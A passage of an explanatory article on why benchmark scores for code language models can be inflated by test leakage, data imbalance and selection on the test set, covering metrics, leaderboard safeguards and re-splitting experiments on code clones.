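# Data snooping, data imbalance and test leakage in the evaluation of language models on software engineering tasks

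## How models are tested on software tasks, and three ways a score can mislead

A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next from large amounts of text and usually code. Developers use such models to write functions, look for security holes and repair bugs. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule. People read a benchmark score as an estimate of how a model would do on new work of the same kind, but that estimate can be too high even when every answer is marked correctly. Test material may have reached the model before the test. The test may contain a different mix of cases from the one programmers meet in their work. The evaluators may also have chosen which result to report after seeing the test scores.

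These faults look different from task to task, so it helps to know how the tasks work.

### Four tasks and their scoring

In **vulnerability detection**, the model reads one function (a named block of code that does one job) and predicts whether it contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Devign, a widely used dataset, contains 27,318 C functions from two open-source projects, QEMU and FFmpeg. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combined it with thirteen other datasets into a common benchmark. Researchers still train and test models on Devign, as in *One Model, Many Skills* (2026).

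Experts rarely have time to judge hundreds of thousands of functions one by one, so most dataset builders take the yes/no labels from commits (recorded changes to a code base) that fix a known vulnerability. They label the old version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable, and the new versions and untouched functions as harmless. But a fixing commit often also changes functions that were not vulnerable. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, drew 50 functions labelled vulnerable from CodeXGLUE's copy of Devign. Three of the researchers reread them and found that only 12 were vulnerable. In SVEN, a small dataset labelled by hand, 47 of 50 were. A high score on Devign therefore shows that a model agrees with Devign's labels, but does not establish that it can find vulnerabilities well.

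**Clone detection.** The model predicts whether two code fragments do the same thing, even if they are written differently. The usual dataset is BigCloneBench, which has over 6 million true clone pairs and 260,000 false ones in Java. The version in CodeXGLUE has about 1.7 million pairs but only 9,134 distinct fragments, so each fragment appears in about 380 pairs on average.

**Code generation.** The model gets a description of a function and writes the body. Evaluators then run the code against unit tests, which are small programs that call the function with set inputs and check what it returns. They don't compare the code word by word with a reference answer, because there are many correct ways to write the same function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind, which has 164 problems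 with an average of 7.7 tests each. One problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from 0; for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the function must return 12.

The standard score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Its general form, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating *n* attempts at a problem (they used 200), counting the number *c* that pass, and asking how often a random draw of *k* from those *n* would contain no success at all:

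$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They then average over the problems. For *k* = 1, the formula reduces to *c*/*n*. If 50 of 200 attempts pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is about 95%, so a pass rate means little without knowing how many attempts it allows. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

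A wrong program can also pass if the tests are too weak to catch its errors. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) ran models' HumanEval answers against a much larger set of tests, and pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3% because some programs that had passed the original tests were wrong.

**Issue fixing.** Real maintenance work means finding the right few lines in a large code base. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) brought this work into testing, with tasks drawn from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. Users there report bugs or request features in "issues", and developers propose changes in "pull requests". Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They then discarded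 any whose fix did not make failing tests pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

A bug in SymPy, an algebra library, serves as a sample task in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). Such a task runs as follows:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and the whole repository as it stood before the fix. On average the issue is 195 words long and the repository has 438,000 lines.
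2. The model edits the code. Its answer takes the form of a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add.
3. The evaluators apply the patch and run tests that they have kept hidden from the model. At least one is a "fail-to-pass" test, which fails on the old code and passes once the bug is gone. For the SymPy bug, this test checks that `kernS` returns the right expression.
4. They also run regression tests, which passed before the fix and must go on passing, to catch repairs that break something else. The median task has 51 of these.
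5. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

The gold patch is the fix that the project's developers wrote, which the benchmark keeps as a reference answer. Gold patches average 33 changed lines, though some are tiny. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints in full one from the web framework Django, which adds two lines that end a login check early if the username or password is missing. A model only has to pass the tests, not reproduce the gold patch. But gold patches are in public repositories, and a model that has seen the gold patch for a task has a clear advantage.

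In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. Some of the unresolved tasks were nearly impossible. One task's hidden test required a warning message whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the issue. So in 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the screened tasks. OpenAIGathered 500 of the remaining tasks into SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026.

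GPT-4o scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on the Verified subset, although only the selection of tasks had changed. Part of that rise may come from a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose when OpenAI compared tasks of similar difficulty, so removing the unfair tasks probably accounts for much of the increase.

An issue-fixing score also depends on the scaffold, which is the surrounding program that lets a model search files and run commands, and on the exact list of tasks. With different scaffolds, GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs 484 of that benchmark's 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.

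### Counting hits and false alarms

For yes/no tasks, everything depends on which errors one counts. Suppose a project has 1,000 functions and 30 of them are vulnerable. The share of positive cases, here 3%, is the base rate. (Ding and colleagues' own dataset, PrimeVul, has about the same: 6,968 vulnerable functions against 228,800 harmless ones.) An invented detector gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
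|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Harmless | 97 | 873 | 970 |
| Total | 121 | 879 | 1,000 |

- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are right: 24 of 121, or 20%.
- **Recall** is the share of real cases found: 24 of 30, or 80%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.32. It stays low if either one is low.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged: 97 of 970, or 10%.

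This detector's accuracy, the share of all its answers that are right, is 89.7%. A program that never flagged anything would reach 97% and find no vulnerabilities. Accuracy is still the usual metric for Devign, while F1 is the usual metric for clone detection, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on Software Engineering Tasks* (2023) uses both metrics in this way.

F1 can also mislead. About 96% of the pairs in the full BigCloneBench collection are true clones, so a program that always answered "clone" would have an F1 of about 0.98. Ding and colleagues object to F1 in vulnerability detection because it combines misses and false alarms into one number, while a security team with mostly harmless code needs above all to limit false alarms. They propose setting the detector's threshold, the score at which it flags code as vulnerable, so that the false-positive rate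 stays under a cap such as 0.5%, and then reporting the share of vulnerabilities it misses.

### Training, validation and test data

The usual way to avoid inflated scores is to divide the data into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Its developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and make the remaining choices, such as the threshold. They use the test set only at the end, to compute the score they publish. Lu and colleagues, for example, shuffled Devign at random and put 80% of the functions into the training set and 10% into each of the other two.

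Developers need a validation set separate from the test set because the data used to choose a model can't then measure its performance accurately. A developer who tries fifty versions and keeps the best favours one that happened to do well on those particular examples, so its score on them is too high, and an accurate score requires new examples. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) advises researchers to split off the test data early and store it separately until the final evaluation.

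This works when one team controls all the data a model sees, but hardly any team working with language models does. Most projects start from a model that a company has pretrained on a vast collection of text and code from the internet. At most, they fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on a smaller dataset of their own. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) points out that the pretraining data may have included part of the test set, and that many companies no longer disclose what they trained on. Splitting the fine-tuning data carefully does not correct for test data the model saw in pretraining.

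Benchmark builders saw the problem early. Codex was trained on code from 54 million public GitHub repositories, and Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because solutions to existing programming exercises were already on GitHub. They then published HumanEval on GitHub too, so writing the problems by hand guarded against leakage only for models with an earlier training cutoff, the date after which nothing enters a model's training data. When Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned their own models for SWE-bench, they drew the training examples from 37 projects that are not in the benchmark. But they started from CodeLlama, which was already pretrained, so this precaution could not affect its pretraining data. They also suggested a more robust remedy, which was to add new tasks continually and test each model on issues from after its training.

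### The three faults, and a dispute over words

**Test leakage** means that test items or their answers reach the model. For example, a programmer copies a function for reading image files from one project into another and renames two variables. A research team then collects both projects, shuffles the functions and splits them into training and test sets. If one copy ends up in each set, the model gets the test item right because it was trained on a near-copy. Leakage through training data, including pretraining data, is called contamination. Leakage can also happen through the test environment, for instance if the repository given to the model still contains the later commit that fixed the bug it is asked to fix.

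**Data imbalance** means that classes or kinds of task occur in very unequal numbers. This is normal in software and does no harm in itself. A score can mislead when the proportions in the test differ from those in real use, or when the metric hides the imbalance. The detector in the table catches 80% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. On a test with 500 functions of each kind, it raises 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, which gives a precision of 89% and an F1 of 0.84. In the project where it has to work, its precision is 20% and its F1 is 0.32.

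**Selection on the test set** means choosing a model, prompt, threshold or run by its test score and then reporting that same score. Suppose a team writes twenty prompts for the same model, runs each on the same 200 test tasks and publishes the best result. If all twenty prompts are equally good and solve half of such tasks in the long run, their scores will still vary by chance, and the best score will typically be several points above 50%. The published score is then too high even though no test item has leaked into the model.

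One common usage of "data snooping" covers both leakage and selection, but authors disagree on what the term means. *Pitfalls in Language Models for Code Intelligence* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on code models, uses it to mean that a model is exposed during training to information it should not have. Statisticians use the term differently, and *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) applies it whenever researchers reuse the same data to draw further conclusions or to choose between models. White gives the example of a fraudulent newsletter that tells half its readers the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The following week, the publisher sends it only to those who got the correct forecast, again with opposite predictions for the two halves. After several months, a sizeable group has received only correct predictions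 from a publisher who knows nothing about the market. The twenty prompts are therefore snooping in White's sense but not in She and colleagues', while a benchmark that slipped into pretraining is snooping in She and colleagues' sense but not in White's, at least if the evaluators ran their test only once.

Other authors fall somewhere between. Arp and colleagues count early experiments on the test set as snooping, along with training on data from the future and cleaning data with knowledge that would not be available in practice. They list tuning parameters on test data as a separate pitfall, yet call it a special case of snooping. *Impact of Data Snooping on Deep Learning Models for Locating Vulnerabilities* (2024) adopts their scheme but lists such tuning under snooping. Evertz and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the paper by Arp and colleagues, use the term "data leakage" when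 evaluation data overlaps with training data. Abu-Mostafa gives the widest definition in *Learning From Data*, a machine-learning course at Caltech, where he teaches that if a data set has affected any step of the learning process, its usefulness for assessing the outcome is compromised.

Data snooping here means using information from the test data, in any way, while building, tuning or choosing a model. This definition is close to Abu-Mostafa's. Test leakage and selection on the test set are two forms of snooping. Evidence of leakage can appear in the training data, the test environment or the model's behaviour, while evidence of selection appears only in the record of what the evaluators tried. Data imbalance is not a form of snooping, because it can distort a model's score even if the model was built and chosen without any information from the test data.

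## What probability theory predicts about inflated scores

Before anyone runs an experiment, simple arithmetic can estimate how much each fault inflates scores. For leakage, the calculation requires the share of test items that reached the model and the model's score on them. For data imbalance, it requires the base rate. For selection on the test set, it requires the number of variants tried and the number of test tasks.

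### Leakage as a weighted average

A benchmark with some leaked items is really two tests mixed together. If *l* is the share of items that leaked, then

$$\text{reported score} = (1-l)\times\text{clean score} + l\times\text{score on leaked items}$$

Suppose 10% of the items leaked, and the model solves 50% of the clean items and 100% of the leaked ones. Its reported score is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%. The inflation is the reported score minus the clean score, which equals the leaked fraction *l* times the difference between the leaked and clean scores. Here that is 10% of 50 points, or 5 points. The same leak would add only 2 points for a model that solves 80% of the clean items, so it inflates the scores of weaker models more.

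Rival models often differ by less than five points, so inflation of that size can change their ranking. The main threat is unequal leakage. For example, model A might solve 52% of clean tasks and model B 50%, with some of the answers leaked to B and none to A. If B solves every leaked task, it overtakes A once more than 4% of the tasks have leaked, which is just over 20 tasks on a benchmark of 500. If the same 10% had leaked to both models and both solved all of it, A would stay ahead and the gap would only shrink from 2 points to 1.8.

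The formula treats the clean score as the model's real ability, which is right only if the leaked items are no easier than the others. They may well be easier, because old and popular tasks have had more time to spread. If the model could have solved 60% of the leaked items without having seen them, its score without the leak would have been 51%, so the leak added 4 points rather than 5.

Researchers also use the formula in reverse, to estimate inflation from measured scores. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) defines the "estimated performance gain" as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items that look clean, which is the inflation term above. Because this measure depends on the leaked share, two leaked items can't change it much, however well the model does on them.

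A 100% score on leaked items is an extreme assumption. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) estimated that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, was contaminated, but found virtually no effect on the score. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the model's training data contained all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and that the model did better on GSM8K after the leaked copies were removed, likely because their format differed from the test's. On a set of LeetCode programming problems, the model scored close to zero with or without the leaked material. So a 10% leak can add 5 points to the score of a model that solves half of the clean tasks, but it may add nothing.

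### One detector at three base rates

For a yes/no task such as vulnerability detection, let π be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of all functions, a share *r*π are vulnerable and flagged, and a share *f*(1 − π) are harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose a detector catches 90% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The table shows its results at three base rates, next to the accuracy of a program that always answers "safe".

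| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "safe" | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 6% | 36% | 0.52 | 90% | 94% | 0.54 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.15 | 90% | 99% | 0.26 |

The detector is the same in every row. With 10,000 functions and a base rate of 1%, it catches 90 of the 100 vulnerable functions and raises 990 false alarms, so a programmer has to check 12 alarms for each real flaw found. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, its developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 10% to about 0.9%, so a cap on that rate as strict as the 0.5% that Ding and colleagues propose makes sense.

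The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between the true answers and the predicted ones. Let *a* be the number of vulnerable functions flagged, *b* the number of vulnerable functions missed, *c* the number of harmless functions flagged and *d* the number of harmless functions left alone. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

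The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to +1, when every answer is right. Coin tossing scores 0 on average. For a program that always answers "safe", the formula gives 0/0. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) handles this case by replacing the empty cells of the confusion matrix with a tiny number and letting it shrink towards zero. The coefficient then also approaches 0, so the program scores 0 despite being 99% accurate.

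The Matthews coefficient also stays the same whichever class is called positive. F1 changes because it leaves out the harmless functions that the detector correctly ignores. In the 1% case, F1 is 0.15 if "vulnerable" is the positive class and 0.95 if "safe" is, while the Matthews coefficient is 0.26 either way. Always answering "clone" on BigCloneBench gives a nearly perfect F1 but a Matthews coefficient of 0.

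It still depends on the base rate, though, as the table shows. Dividing every count by the total gives a shorter form, where *q* = *r*π + *f*(1 − π) is the share of all functions that the detector flags:

$$\text{MCC} = (r-f)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Comparisons between papers are risky when their test sets have different base rates. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* defends the coefficient but includes an example in which the worse classifier scores higher. Classifier A, with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30%, has a coefficient of 0.4 on balanced data. Classifier B, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, has a coefficient of 0.3 on a test set with a base rate of 5%.

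Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases correctly left unflagged, does not change with the base rate. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, therefore recommend it when test sets differ, and also propose a balanced version of the Matthews coefficient. Metrics that ignore the base rate are good for comparing detectors but poor for deciding whether to install one. The detector in the table has a balanced accuracy of 90% in all three rows, including the one where eleven of twelve alarms are false.

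No choice of metric solves the problem of wrong labels. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* argues that advocates of the Matthews coefficient overstate its value, partly because errors in the reference labels change it. Suppose that only 24% of the functions labelled vulnerable really are, as in the Devign sample that Ding and colleagues rechecked, and that all the "harmless" labels are right. On a balanced test set, a detector that classified every function correctly would then have a Matthews coefficient of only 0.37.

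It is probably most useful to report recall (*r*) and the false-positive rate (*f*), so that readers can convert the results to the base rate of their own project. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations for medical imaging, likewise asks researchers to check that the share of positive cases in a study matches the intended population. The conversion assumes that *r* and *f* stay the same in the new setting, which may not be true if, for example, the harmless functions in the test are unusually easy to recognise.

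Tasks without yes/no answers can have the same problem. A model that fixes 80% of easy bugs and 20% of hard ones has a pass@1 of 74% on a benchmark where 90% of the bugs are easy, but 50% in a project where half are easy.

### The best of twenty variants

Take again the team with several equally good prompts, each with a true score of 50%, and let *k* be the number of prompts. On a test of *n* tasks, the measured score of a single prompt varies around its true value *p* with a standard error of

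$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

For *p* = 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 3.9 points on the 164 tasks of HumanEval. If the prompts' errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The team can expect its highest-scoring prompt to score about 54% on 500 tasks and 57% on 164, even though no prompt's true score is above 50%.

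| Variants tried | Expected excess, 500 tasks | Expected excess, 164 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 2.6 points | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 6.0 points |
| 20 | 4.2 points | 7.3 points |

Most of the excess comes from the first few variants, so a team that tried five is not much safer than one that tried twenty. Some authors approximate the exact multiplier with √(2 ln *k*), but *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) notes that this works only for large *k*. For four variants, the exact multiplier is 1.03, while the approximation gives 1.67. For twenty variants on 500 tasks, the exact multiplier gives an excess of 4.2 points and the approximation gives 5.5.

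Independent errors are a pessimistic assumption, because all the variants face the same tasks. If the test happens to contain many easy tasks, all twenty scores rise together, which does not help any one variant get the highest score. Only the part of the error that differs between variants can inflate the winner's score. If the variants' results have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For example, if twenty prompts each solve half of 500 tasks, and any two of them agree (both succeed or both fail) on 90% of the tasks, ρ is 0.8 and the excess falls from 4.2 to 1.9 points.

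Real models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, versus the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. By the arithmetic above, this similarity would cut the excess by more than a third. Results from different prompts for a single model are probably even more similar.

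Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, checked the prediction on their own program, which tries many small prediction models on a table of data and reports the best test score. Using the shortcut and assuming independent errors, they predicted an excess of 1.30 percentage points but measured 0.27. Part of the difference arises because they measured the excess over a model chosen on separate validation data, not over the average model. The excess was zero on two thirds of the datasets, because choosing on validation data and choosing on test data gave equally good models, but it was 3.25 points on one. The figure that assumes independent errors is best read as an upper limit, and a lead smaller than that limit deserves suspicion.

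The bias is also largest when the variants are equally good. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that real differences between them can only reduce it. If one prompt is far better than the rest, it scores highest mainly because of its quality rather than luck.

### Using one test set again and again

So far the team has written all its prompts before seeing a score. More often, people look at a result, change something and test again, so each new variant depends on earlier scores. Statisticians call this adaptive use. The largest error among *k* scores grows roughly like √(log *k* / *n*) when the variants are fixed in advance, but it can grow much faster, like √(*k*/*n*), when they are chosen adaptively.

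*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how scores can be inflated in a prediction contest where competitors answer yes/no questions and a public leaderboard displays their scores. An attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that scored above 50%, and takes the majority answer among them for each question. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 submissions, the best single submission would score about 52.6%, while the majority vote would score about 61%. On new questions, both would score about 50%.

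Scores can be inflated without anyone cheating. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 attributes each and labeled every point at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Half the points were used for training and the other half were set aside as test data, called a holdout set. The analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training half, kept those whose correlation had the same sign and was large enough in the holdout half, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set.

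The same inflation occurs when language models rewrite their own instructions. Hu and Tang had Qwen models propose four rewrites per round, score them on the same small set of items in every round, and keep the best one if it beat the current instruction. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 fresh items, and with 256 items it was 1 to 5 points higher. The tasks were classifying questions and customer queries and solving school mathematics, not programming, but many prompt-tuning tools use the same procedure.

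The "keep it if it beats the current one" rule can mislead even with a single candidate. Suppose a change lowers the true score by 2 points, and the comparison has a standard error of 2 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain will be about 3 points too high on average, according to Hu and Tang's formula.

#### The reusable holdout

The safest answer to adaptive use is a new test set for every decision, but new tasks are expensive. Dwork and colleagues instead place a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can use the training data freely and can ask the program for, say, the accuracy of a classifier. It works like this:

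1. The organiser sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for how many times the program may reveal a holdout result.
2. For each question, the program computes the accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. It compares the difference with the threshold, after adding some random noise to the threshold.
4. If the difference is smaller, the program returns the training accuracy. With 81% on the training set and 79% on the holdout set, the analyst sees 81% and learns only that the two roughly agree.
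5. If the difference is larger, the program returns the holdout accuracy plus a little noise and takes one from the budget. With 90% and 78%, the analyst sees something close to 78%.
6. Once the budget is gone, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. If no answer depends much on a single test item, the analyst can't gradually fit a classifier to the particular items in the holdout set. The number of questions the analyst can safely ask can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them use any of the budget. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy, but Dwork and colleagues used a smaller threshold and less noise in that simulation than their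 proof requires.

#### The Ladder

A leaderboard has an easier job, because it only has to keep an accurate record of the best result so far. Blum and Hardt use this to simplify the remedy:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as 1 point.
2. A competitor submits answers, and the organiser's program scores them on the hidden test set.
3. If the score beats the competitor's previous best by more than the step, the program publishes it, rounded to a whole number of steps, and it becomes the new best.
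4. Otherwise the program shows the previous best again.

If the best score so far is 60%, the Ladder reports 60% for a submission that scores 60.7% and 61% for one that scores 61.4%. The competitor learns nothing from small changes in score, so the majority-vote attack has almost no information to combine. The Ladder's error grows only as the cube root of (log *k*)/*n*, and Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than the square root of that ratio.

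A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the step from the data. It compares the new submission with the previous best item by item, takes the standard deviation *s* of the differences, and requires an improvement of more than *s*/√*n*. If two models differ on 40 of 500 tasks, the step is about 1.3 points. A new model that solves 25 of those 40 tasks and fails the other 15 is 2 points better than the previous best, so it passes. One that solves 22 and fails 18 is 0.8 points better, so it does not. When they replayed 1,785 submissions to a real contest through this version, the ranking hardly changed, though there had been little overfitting to prevent.

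If the Ladder keeps a separate record for each competitor, people can get around it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed to keep the error within a fixed limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt had suggested keeping one record per place on the leaderboard instead, which removes the advantage of opening extra accounts.

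Both remedies would be hard to apply to today's programming benchmarks. They require an organiser who controls access to the hidden answers, but anyone can download HumanEval or SWE-bench and run the tests privately as often as they like. Thresholdout also needs a separate set of similar tasks to serve as the training data. The benchmarks are also small, so their scores are less precise. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard calculation allows 257,397 models, all fixed in advance, with a 95% chance that every score is within 1 point of the truth. For 20 models and 500 tasks, a standard bound with the same 95% chance guarantees only that every score is within about 8 points. Neither remedy prevents contamination from inflating scores, since a model that has memorised the answers scores highly on its first submission.

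### One score, several explanations

Suppose a model that would solve 50% of the tasks in real use has a published score of 55% on 500 tasks. Leakage could explain the gap if 10% of the tasks leaked and the model solved all of them. Data snooping could also explain it if the team reported the best of about 50 variants with independent errors. So could data imbalance, if the model solves 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and 58% of the benchmark is easy compared with 50% of real work. Readers can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

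Probability theory shows how *l*, π and *k* affect scores, but it doesn't give their values. Finding *l* requires access to the training data or indirect evidence from the model's behaviour, and the score on leaked items must still be measured separately. The base rate π varies between projects and depends on whether one counts functions, files or commits. Only evaluators who kept a record of the variants they dropped know *k*.

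## Experiments that re-split the data

A random split can put similar items in both the training set and the test set. Programmers copy files between projects, and functions from the same project share names and coding style. Re-splitting experiments measure how much a model's score depends on this similarity. Researchers keep the model the same, change the rule that divides the data, and compare the scores.

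### Copied files

The first careful measurement came from Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*. Allamanis's program finds near-duplicates in three steps:

1. It reduces each file to its identifiers (the names of variables, functions and so on) and its literals (fixed values such as numbers and strings). Comments and spacing drop out.
2. For each pair of files, it computes the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items the two files share divided by the number found in either. It does this once counting each distinct item a single time, and once counting repeats.
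3. It calls the files duplicates if the first similarity is above 0.8 and the second above 0.7.

Suppose someone copies a file with 50 distinct names and values and renames two variables. The two files share 48 of 52 distinct items, a similarity of 0.92, so the copy passes the first threshold. If the copier renames six, the similarity is 44/56, or 0.79, and the program misses the copy. Allamanis read 200 of the pairs the program flagged and found no false positives.

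Allamanis then ran the program on ten published collections of code. Their builders had already tried to remove exact copies, yet surplus near-copies still made up between 4.7% and 68.7% of each collection. In Java-Large, a set of about 1.9 million files, a random 60/40 split leaves 24.1% of the test files with a near-copy in the training set. Assigning whole projects to one side or the other cuts this to 8.9%. Some overlap remains because people also copy code between projects.

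To measure how much duplicates inflated scores, Allamanis trained models on data that still contained them and scored each model on two test sets, one that included near-copies of training files and one with no duplicates.

| Task | Model | With copies | Without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word or symbol of code (accuracy) | small neural network | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| The same, names only (accuracy) | small neural network | 17.7% | 8.6% |
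| Naming functions (F1) | code2vec | 51.0% | 44.7% |
| Naming variables (accuracy) | JsNice | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Completing text strings (accuracy) | PHOG | 43.9% | 25.6% |

Scores dropped most on names and strings, probably because they are rare and hard to guess unless the model has seen the same file. Retraining the small network without duplicates gave 49.2%, almost the same as the 49.1% in the table, so the duplicates had raised its score without making it better at new code. The inflation grew with network size, since larger networks can memorise more. The models in the table are tiny by today's standards, so the exact drops are mostly of historical interest, but the effect of size suggests that duplicates could distort comparisons between small and large models even more now.

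Removing duplicates isn't always right. JsNice restores readable names to JavaScript code, and its users often submit files that bundle several versions of well-known libraries, so recognising copied code is part of the tool's task.

### Clones with an unfamiliar purpose

Training and test programs can overlap in what they do without sharing a line of code. A clone detector trained on hundreds of sorting programs may learn to recognize sorting rather than to judge whether two programs do the same thing. If the test pairs also contain sorting programs, readers can't tell from its score which skill it learned.

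Liu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities?*, separated these possibilities using OJClone, which contains 500 student solutions to each of 104 programming exercises. Two solutions are clones if they solve the same exercise. The usual split puts each solution in either the training set or the test set, but both sets contain solutions to every exercise. Liu and colleagues divided the exercises into seven groups of 14 or 15. For each group, they trained a detector on pairs from that group and tested it on all seven, which gave 49 combinations.

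Two neural detectors, ASTNN and TBCCD, both had an average F1 of 0.96 on the exercises they had trained on. On other exercises, ASTNN fell to 0.42 and TBCCD to 0.48. Training on more exercises recovered about a third of this loss. With 89 exercises in the training data, the detectors scored 0.61 and 0.63 on unfamiliar ones, though the gains had largely levelled off by 60 exercises.

Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, found that the developers of nine leading clone detectors had all still tested them on functionalities that were also in the training data. They retrained three of the detectors on a sample of BigCloneBench that covers 23 functionalities equally, holding out one functionality at a time. Compared with the results in the detectors' original papers, F1 fell from 95% to 86% for CodeBERT, from 94% to 77% for ASTNN and from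 98% to 67% for CodeGrid. Those papers used other samples of BigCloneBench, so the split wasn't the only change.

When Kitsios and colleagues trained the same detectors on BigCloneBench and tested them on pairs of answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow, accuracy was between 49% and 51%. Half of the pairs were clones, so random guessing would have been about as accurate. F1 was between 64% and 66%, but a program that always answered "clone" would have had an F1 of 67%.

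Kitsios and colleagues also tested three general language models, with one clone pair and one non-clone pair as examples in the prompt. F1 fell by only 3 points on average when the examples had a different functionality from the test pair. "Unseen" here means only that the functionality was missing from the examples in the prompt. Kitsios and colleagues say the models probably had many of the functionalities in their pretraining data, so the small drop doesn't show that the models can handle completely new ones.

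A more recent experiment replaced the whole test set. In *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection*, Heinze (2026) trained five neural detectors on BigCloneBench and ran them on four other collections of Java code. Their F1 was 0.93 to 0.95 on BigCloneBench and fell by about 41% on average on the other collections. By the arithmetic above, a classifier that always answers "clone" would have matched or beaten all five detectors on three of the four collections.

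On the fourth dataset, SeSaMe, the ranking of tools reversed. SeSaMe contains pairs of methods (functions that belong to a class) from large open-source projects, and people judged how similar the methods in each pair were. Two conventional tools that compare normalised text, NIL and NiCad, had F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.63, while the best neural detector scored 0.57. On BigCloneBench, the same two tools had found only 1% of the clones.

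#### What BigCloneBench calls a clone

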